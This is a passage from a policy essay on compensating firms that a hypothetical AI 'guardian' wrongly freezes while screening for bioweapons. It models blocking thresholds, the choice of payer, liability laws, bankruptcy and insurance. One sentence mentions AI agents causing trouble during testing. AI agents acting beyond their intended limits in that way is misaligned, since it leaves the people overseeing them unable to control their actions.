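If the laboratory's chance of winning is *p*, the lawsuit is worth €1.8 million × *p* − €200,000 on average. That equals the fund's €1 million when *p* is two thirds. If *p* is lower, the laboratory does better by taking the fund's money. Under a rule that required fault, *p* would nearly always be lower, because a guardian that acted on strong evidence was not careless. A firm that has just been through a 90-day freeze may also not survive a four-year lawsuit, so many owners would accept the €1 million even with a three-in-four chance of winning.

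The supplier who lost a €10,000 order gains even more from the fund, as long as the rules cover people whom the guardian did not freeze. No lawyer would spend four years in court on a claim that small. With the fund, the supplier submits the cancelled order and the dates of the freeze, and receives the full €10,000.

The laboratory gives up a public hearing as well as the €800,000. In a lawsuit it could demand the guardian's logs, question the people who relied on the ministry's report, and obtain a judgment to show a bank or a customer. The administrators of a fund that requires little evidence also learn little about what happened. They could partly make up for this by including with every payment a signed statement that the freeze was a mistake, and by sending the case file to an inspector who looks for repeated errors. Otherwise the outcome resembles that of the American settlements,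 which paid thousands of people without determining whether a vaccine had hurt them.

The waiver is harder to defend. A vaccine manufacturer that contributes through a tax is protected from lawsuits it would otherwise face, which is a kind of bargain. An operator with immunity would be asking the laboratory to give up a claim that no court would hear, so the waiver's only practical effect would be to keep the case from any tribunal that the guardian's treaty had set up. It would be fairer to pay the €1 million within 60 days and let the laboratory ask that tribunal for the other €800,000.

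## Where the money comes from and how paying changes the enforcer's conduct

The laboratory has little reason to care who pays, as long as it is paid in full. The choice of payer matters more to everyone else, because it may change how the operator runs the guardian. An operator that pays nothing for mistakes may become careless, while one that pays too much may hesitate to stop a real plague.

### Five possible payers

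| Payer | Why it might be fair | Ability to pay | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built the model and earned money from it | Varies by company | Better models, but no faster review of a freeze |
| Operator | Runs the guardian and answers for it | Only as good as its funding | Strong, possibly too strong |
| Member states | Authorised the guardian to protect their people | Usually good | Weak unless they supervise the operator |
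| Insurer | Took on the risk for a premium | Good up to the policy limit | Works through premiums and conditions |
| Everyone protected | Gained from the protection | Very good | None |

The developer is the obvious payer when the model was faulty, for example because it could not tell a vaccine strain from a dangerous virus. But the operator decides how sure the guardian must be before it acts and how quickly to review a freeze. If the developer paid for every mistake, the operator could leave the laboratory frozen for 90 days without paying any compensation.

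An insurer collects the money in premiums before it pays anything out, so the cost ends up with whoever bought the policy.

The people the guardian protects could pay most easily. An operator that wrongs 100 firms a year and owes each €1.85 million would need €185 million, or about 2 cents per person on Earth. Governments would have to collect it. If they divided it as they divide the UN's regular budget, the United States would pay 22%, or about €41 million, and the poorest countries would pay 0.001%, or €1,850 each. A government that had refused to join the guardian's treaty would have a fair case for paying nothing, even if the guardian made its people safer.

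The public can therefore afford to pay compensation, but only the operator controls each freeze, and the operator may not have the money.

### How paying changes the decision to block

A simple model helps with dividing the bill between them. Let *p* be the chance that a threat is real, *H* the harm that a block prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of blocking an innocent person. Blocking does more good than harm on average when

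*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*).

For the laboratory, *C* is €1.8 million. If the suspected weapon would do €100 million of harm, the threshold is about 1.8%. At a 1% chance, a freeze prevents €1 million of harm on average but costs innocent people €1.78 million, so the guardian should leave the laboratory alone. At 2%, it prevents €2 million and costs €1.76 million, so the guardian should act.

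An operator that considers only its own costs will use a different threshold. If it pays a share *a* of *C* and bears a share *b* of *H*, it blocks when *p* exceeds *aC*/(*aC* + *bH*).

| Share of *C* it pays | Share of *H* it bears | It blocks when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1.8% |
| None | Any | 0% |
| All | 1% | 64% |
| 10% | 1% | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.8% |

An operator that never pays for wrongful blocks would act on even very weak suspicion. Suppose it froze 1,000 laboratories that each had a 0.1% chance of making a weapon. It would probably stop one attack and prevent €100 million of harm, but the other 999 laboratories would lose nearly €1.8 billion in total.

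Making the operator pay for everything can be just as bad if it has little to lose from an attack. Suppose 100 laboratories each had a 50% chance of making a weapon. An operator that acted only when the chance was at least 64% would leave them all alone. It would save €90 million in compensation and allow about 50 attacks, which would do €5 billion of harm.

Whether a guardian is more likely to block too much or too little depends on who runs it. A company would bear little of the harm from a plague, since most of the dead would be strangers and courts seldom make protectors pay for failing to protect. The relatives of the men killed at Srebrenica, for example, could not even sue the UN. But an official at a state security agency who misses a plot may lose their career, while hardly anybody will remember a laboratory they froze by mistake. Such officials already have strong reasons to block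 too much, so a large bill for wrongful blocks would improve their judgement.

The operator can bear less than the laboratory receives. Its threshold is right whenever it pays the same share of *C* as it bears of *H*. An operator that bears 1% of the harm from an attack should therefore bear €18,000 of the laboratory's €1.8 million loss. The laboratory would still claim the full sum from the operator, and the member states would reimburse the operator for the other €1,782,000. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che called this kind of separation between what the defendant pays and what the claimant receives "decoupling" in 1991.

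This seems the best division of the bill, though nobody could measure an operator's share of *H* precisely, and an operator would have an interest in understating it. An inspector could instead read the guardian's logs to see what probabilities it had been acting on. The states could then raise the operator's share of the bill if the guardian had begun to freeze firms on a 0.5% chance, or lower it if the guardian was ignoring threats at 30%.

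### What the model leaves out

The model treats *p* as fixed, but a guardian can often find out more before it acts. Suppose *p* is 10% and an inspection costs €20,000. Freezing without an inspection would cost innocent laboratories €1.62 million on average, so the inspection is well worth its cost, but an operator that never pays for wrongful freezes saves €20,000 by skipping it. Compensation also discourages long freezes, because an operator that owes about €6,700 in running costs for every extra day has a reason to read an inspector's report on the day it arrives.

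The model also assumes that the operator pays for every mistake, but in practice it would pay only for those that somebody discovers. False predictions are rarely discovered, so acting on guesses about people would be cheaper for the operator than acting on checkable facts, which is the opposite of what a sensible public would want. Making the operator pay into a shared pool for people who were never convicted would reduce this incentive.

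For the disasters that a guardian exists to prevent, the formula sets an alarmingly low threshold. If *H* is €10 billion, the threshold falls to about 0.018%, or one in 5,600. A guardian acting at that level would freeze roughly 5,600 laboratories to stop one plot, and all but one of them would be innocent. If *H* is the end of humanity, almost any suspicion would be enough. Anyone who thinks that innocent people have rights will want a minimum probability below which the guardian may not act, even when the formula would allow it. Compensation would at least make the cost visible, because those 5,600 freezes would add €10 billion to public spending.

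Finally, paying compensation may not change how a guardian AI behaves, because it has no salary or shareholders. The weight it gives to the losses of innocent people would depend on how its designers trained it, not on whether anybody paid for those losses. Money can influence only the people who set its threshold, hire its inspectors and review its decisions.

People who cause harm may not notice the compensation if someone else pays it. The law professor Joanna Schwartz studied civil rights cases against the police in 44 large American jurisdictions between 2006 and 2011. Officers paid 0.02% of the more than $730 million that the plaintiffs received, and their employers paid almost all the rest. The engineer who set a guardian's threshold might similarly never hear about the laboratory's claim. An operator could prevent that by charging each payment to the budget of the team that made the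 mistake.

Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, makes the best case for relying on liability in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He argues that governments do not know which precautions would make an advanced AI safe, so they should make companies pay for harm and let them work out how to avoid it. This argument applies well to a guardian's accuracy, which no regulator could improve by issuing instructions, but less well to its threshold, because lawmakers can write a number into the treaty.

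Weil also recognises that some harms are too large for anyone to pay for. He would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Suppose the fault that froze the laboratory had a one in 1,000 chance of freezing 10,000 laboratories instead. The expected loss from that larger failure is €18 million, ten times what the laboratory lost. A charge that large would make a timid operator even more timid, so it would be better to charge the developer, and only when the model was faulty.

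### Whether a duty to pay becomes a licence to harm

Someone who may do harm as long as they pay for it can come to see the payment as a price. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed supplied the usual terms in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). A property rule protects your house, because anyone who wants it has to get you to agree to a price. Under a liability rule, someone can take a thing without your consent by paying a value that a court sets, as when a government takes land for a road. A few rights are inalienable, which means the law will not let you sell them.

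A property rule would not work for a guardian's blocks, since a real plotter would never consent to one. Calabresi and Melamed described a version of the liability rule that fits much better. Under it, a resident may stop a factory from polluting but has to compensate its owner. The Supreme Court of Arizona reached the same result that year in *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* A developer had built a retirement town close to an existing cattle feedlot, whose flies and smell made some of the homes hard to sell. The court ordered the feedlot to move and the developer to pay for the move. The wrongly blocked laboratory has a stronger claim to compensation than the feedlot, because the feedlot was a nuisance.

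The danger is that an operator will treat compensation as a fee. Suppose a company runs the guardian and has a vaccine business that would gain €5 million if the laboratory lost its contract. The company could freeze the laboratory, pay it €1.8 million in compensation and still gain €3.2 million. Calabresi and Melamed used theft to explain why the law needs more than compensation in such cases. If thieves only had to pay for what they took, anyone could force a sale at a price set by a court. The liability rule should therefore cover only blocks that the guardian makes within its authority and on sufficient evidence. If the operator exceeds those limits, a court should be able to cancel the freeze, take away the profit and punish the people responsible.

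Payment can also weaken people's reluctance to do harm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. At those six, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

The effect of a fine of a few dollars is weak evidence of how an operator would respond to a bill for €1.8 million. It is more worrying as evidence about the operator's staff, who would not be paying and might feel that compensation had settled the matter. They would find it harder to feel that way if the person in charge had to apologise to the director face to face. The treaty should forbid some acts, such as torturing a suspect, rather than leave them to the liability rule, so that no operator can budget for them.

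### Which AI laws would reach a wrongful block

Under current American law, the laboratory would probably have to show that somebody was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. A system that prevents plagues would look more useful than most.

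The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022 to help victims bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 because stakeholders could not agree, which leaves such claims to national law. The directive might have helped the laboratory obtain the guardian's logs, but would not have helped it win against an operator that had taken proper care.

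The EU's revised product liability rules require a defect but not proof of carelessness. A guardian that acted sensibly on misleading evidence may not be defective. The rules would not cover the laboratory's lost contract. The director could use them if the accusation had caused a medically recognised psychological illness, but not for ordinary distress or a damaged reputation.

A guardian might fall outside the product rules if its developer ran it privately and never supplied it to anyone. Recent incidents in which AI agents caused trouble during testing have drawn attention to this kind of gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for liability legislation, including from Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

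The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has drafted a much stricter law for American states. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". It would be no defence that the model had acted on its own. All developers who contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable.

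The threshold for catastrophic harm is 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. One frozen laboratory falls far below this threshold. A guardian that wrongly shut down a country's payment system would meet it. Whether 10,000 frozen laboratories would is less clear, because wasted salaries may not count as property damage. But deaths and property damage are added up over twelve months, so many smaller mistakes could eventually make the law apply to a developer.

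The bill exempts companies that only use a model, and it cancels contracts that would make them cover the developer's liability. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the model. That reasoning supports protecting a start-up with a chatbot, but it applies poorly to a guardian's operator, which may be a powerful state and decides when to lift a freeze. The bill would also make the guardian's developer pay for a mass wrongful freeze but not for a plague that the guardian failed to stop. The developer would therefore pay all of *C* and very little of *H*, which would encourage it to build a timid guardian.

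A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Its stated purposes include no catastrophe threshold, but American product liability generally excludes purely financial losses, and most of the laboratory's losses were of that kind.

Illinois has considered protecting developers instead. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee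 on 22 May 2026.

The bill's shield would not stop the laboratory's claim. It applies more to an AI that helps someone make a plague than to one that tries to prevent it. It covers only harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. A mistaken freeze under legal authority is not normally a crime.

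Two drafts in the US Congress come closer to covering the laboratory's case. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The laboratory is a third party, but the developer could argue that the freeze was intended, since it had built the guardian to freeze laboratories that looked dangerous.

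| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Would it help one wrongly frozen laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI liability directive | Withdrawn | Only against a careless defendant |
| Revised EU product liability rules | In effect from 9 December | No, though the director might claim for psychological illness |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Model bill | No, the harm is too small |
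| Illinois SB 3444 | Back in committee since May | No, and it would not block the claim either |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Possibly |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possibly, if a mistaken freeze counts as unintended |

All of these deal mainly with AI that does something its makers did not want. A guardian typically errs by taking an intended action against the wrong person, so the treaty that authorises it would need its own liability rule as well as the operator's consent to a tribunal.

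### What a claim is worth against a bankrupt company

A company that owes compensation may run out of money before it pays. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI characters, was valued at $1 billion in 2023 (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its debts were more than $50 million (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

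Koebler reports that the company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. A guardian's operator could likewise make very few mistakes and still go bankrupt because computing cost more than its customers would pay, leaving the people it had harmed without compensation.

Character.AI then auctioned its assets. The winning bid for the app and its models was worth more than $32 million, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales would raise about $45 million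 in cash, which is less than the company owes. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

Nobody yet knows what the families will receive. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with security over the company's assets are generally paid first, followed by the costs of the case. People with injury claims usually share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Creditors often have an official committee to argue for them, but Character.AI's creditors had none when the company filed, although it listed more than 200 interested parties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

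*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes the company's request to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. The buyer in such a sale generally owes nothing to the people the company harmed, who must seek payment from the sale money instead. Creditors had to file most objections to the sale by 18 November, six days before bids were due, so they had to decide whether to object without knowing the price.

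If a guardian changed hands on the same terms, its new owner could keep running it and owe the laboratory nothing. Suppose the old operator's assets sold for €45 million. After €20 million went to secured lenders and €5 million to the costs of the bankruptcy, €20 million would be left for the other creditors. If the guardian had wrongly frozen 100 laboratories, which lost €180 million between them, and the operator also owed suppliers €20 million, these creditors would get 10 cents for each euro they were owed. The laboratory would receive €180,000 of its €1.8 million claim, enough for 27 days of running costs.

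The prospect of bankruptcy also changes how a company behaves beforehand, which the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. A company with €45 million can pay for 25 wrongful freezes at €1.8 million each. The 26th costs it nothing because it has no money left, so its threshold for blocking falls to zero. An operator in financial trouble would therefore be more reckless, and its victims would also be less likely to be paid.

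Making owners pay is a partial answer. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would hold liable anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day management, but not passive investors. This would stop a rich company from avoiding payment by running a guardian through a subsidiary with no assets, but it would not help if the parent company were also bankrupt.

### Insurance and money set aside beforehand

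Insurance can cover losses much larger than the operator's own wealth. Tran observes that private insurance works best when victims are easy to identify and their losses are easy to measure, and that major insurers have begun to test policies for chatbot errors. For catastrophic risks such as nuclear accidents, the state often has to provide cover beyond what private insurers will sell.

A mistaken freeze is easy to insure in one respect, because the bank knows whose account the guardian froze and for how long. But insurers depend on losses being independent, and one faulty update could freeze thousands of firms' accounts at once. Weil told Filan that policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion. If an update froze the accounts of 10,000 laboratories and each lost as much as the laboratory in the example, the total loss would be €18 billion.

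An ordinary liability policy might also not cover the claim, because such policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, and a guardian freezes accounts on purpose. An operator would need a policy that expressly covered deliberate blocks of people who turn out to be innocent.

Insurers can improve their customers' conduct. *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (Rappaport, 2017) describes insurers that press American police departments to change their rules and training. The city of Maywood, California, disbanded its police force in 2010 after losing its insurance. A guardian's insurer could demand faster reviews or a higher threshold for action, but it would need to see confidential evidence to judge the risk. Its threat to withdraw cover also might not be credible, because governments would be unlikely to switch off their protection against plagues just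 because it was uninsured.

Each American nuclear power station carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, which gives every owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. This arrangement would not work for a single guardian AI, because there would be no other operators to share the bill.

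Money set aside beforehand is simpler. If an independent trustee holds it for victims, it should stay out of the operator's bankruptcy, and there is no insurer to argue with about exclusions. It also preserves the operator's incentive, since the operator eventually gets back every euro not paid to victims. But a deposit ties up a lot of money. If the operator borrowed the €925 million suggested earlier at 6% and the deposit earned 3%, it would cost about €28 million a year, on top of the compensation itself. More seriously, the deposit would be far too small to cover a mass error.

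The operator should therefore use the deposit for the mistakes it expects to make every year and buy insurance for rarer ones. The member states would have to cover the rest under their promise to pay awards from their own treasuries. If a faulty update cost laboratories €18 billion and insurance covered losses up to €10 billion, the states would pay the remaining €8 billion.
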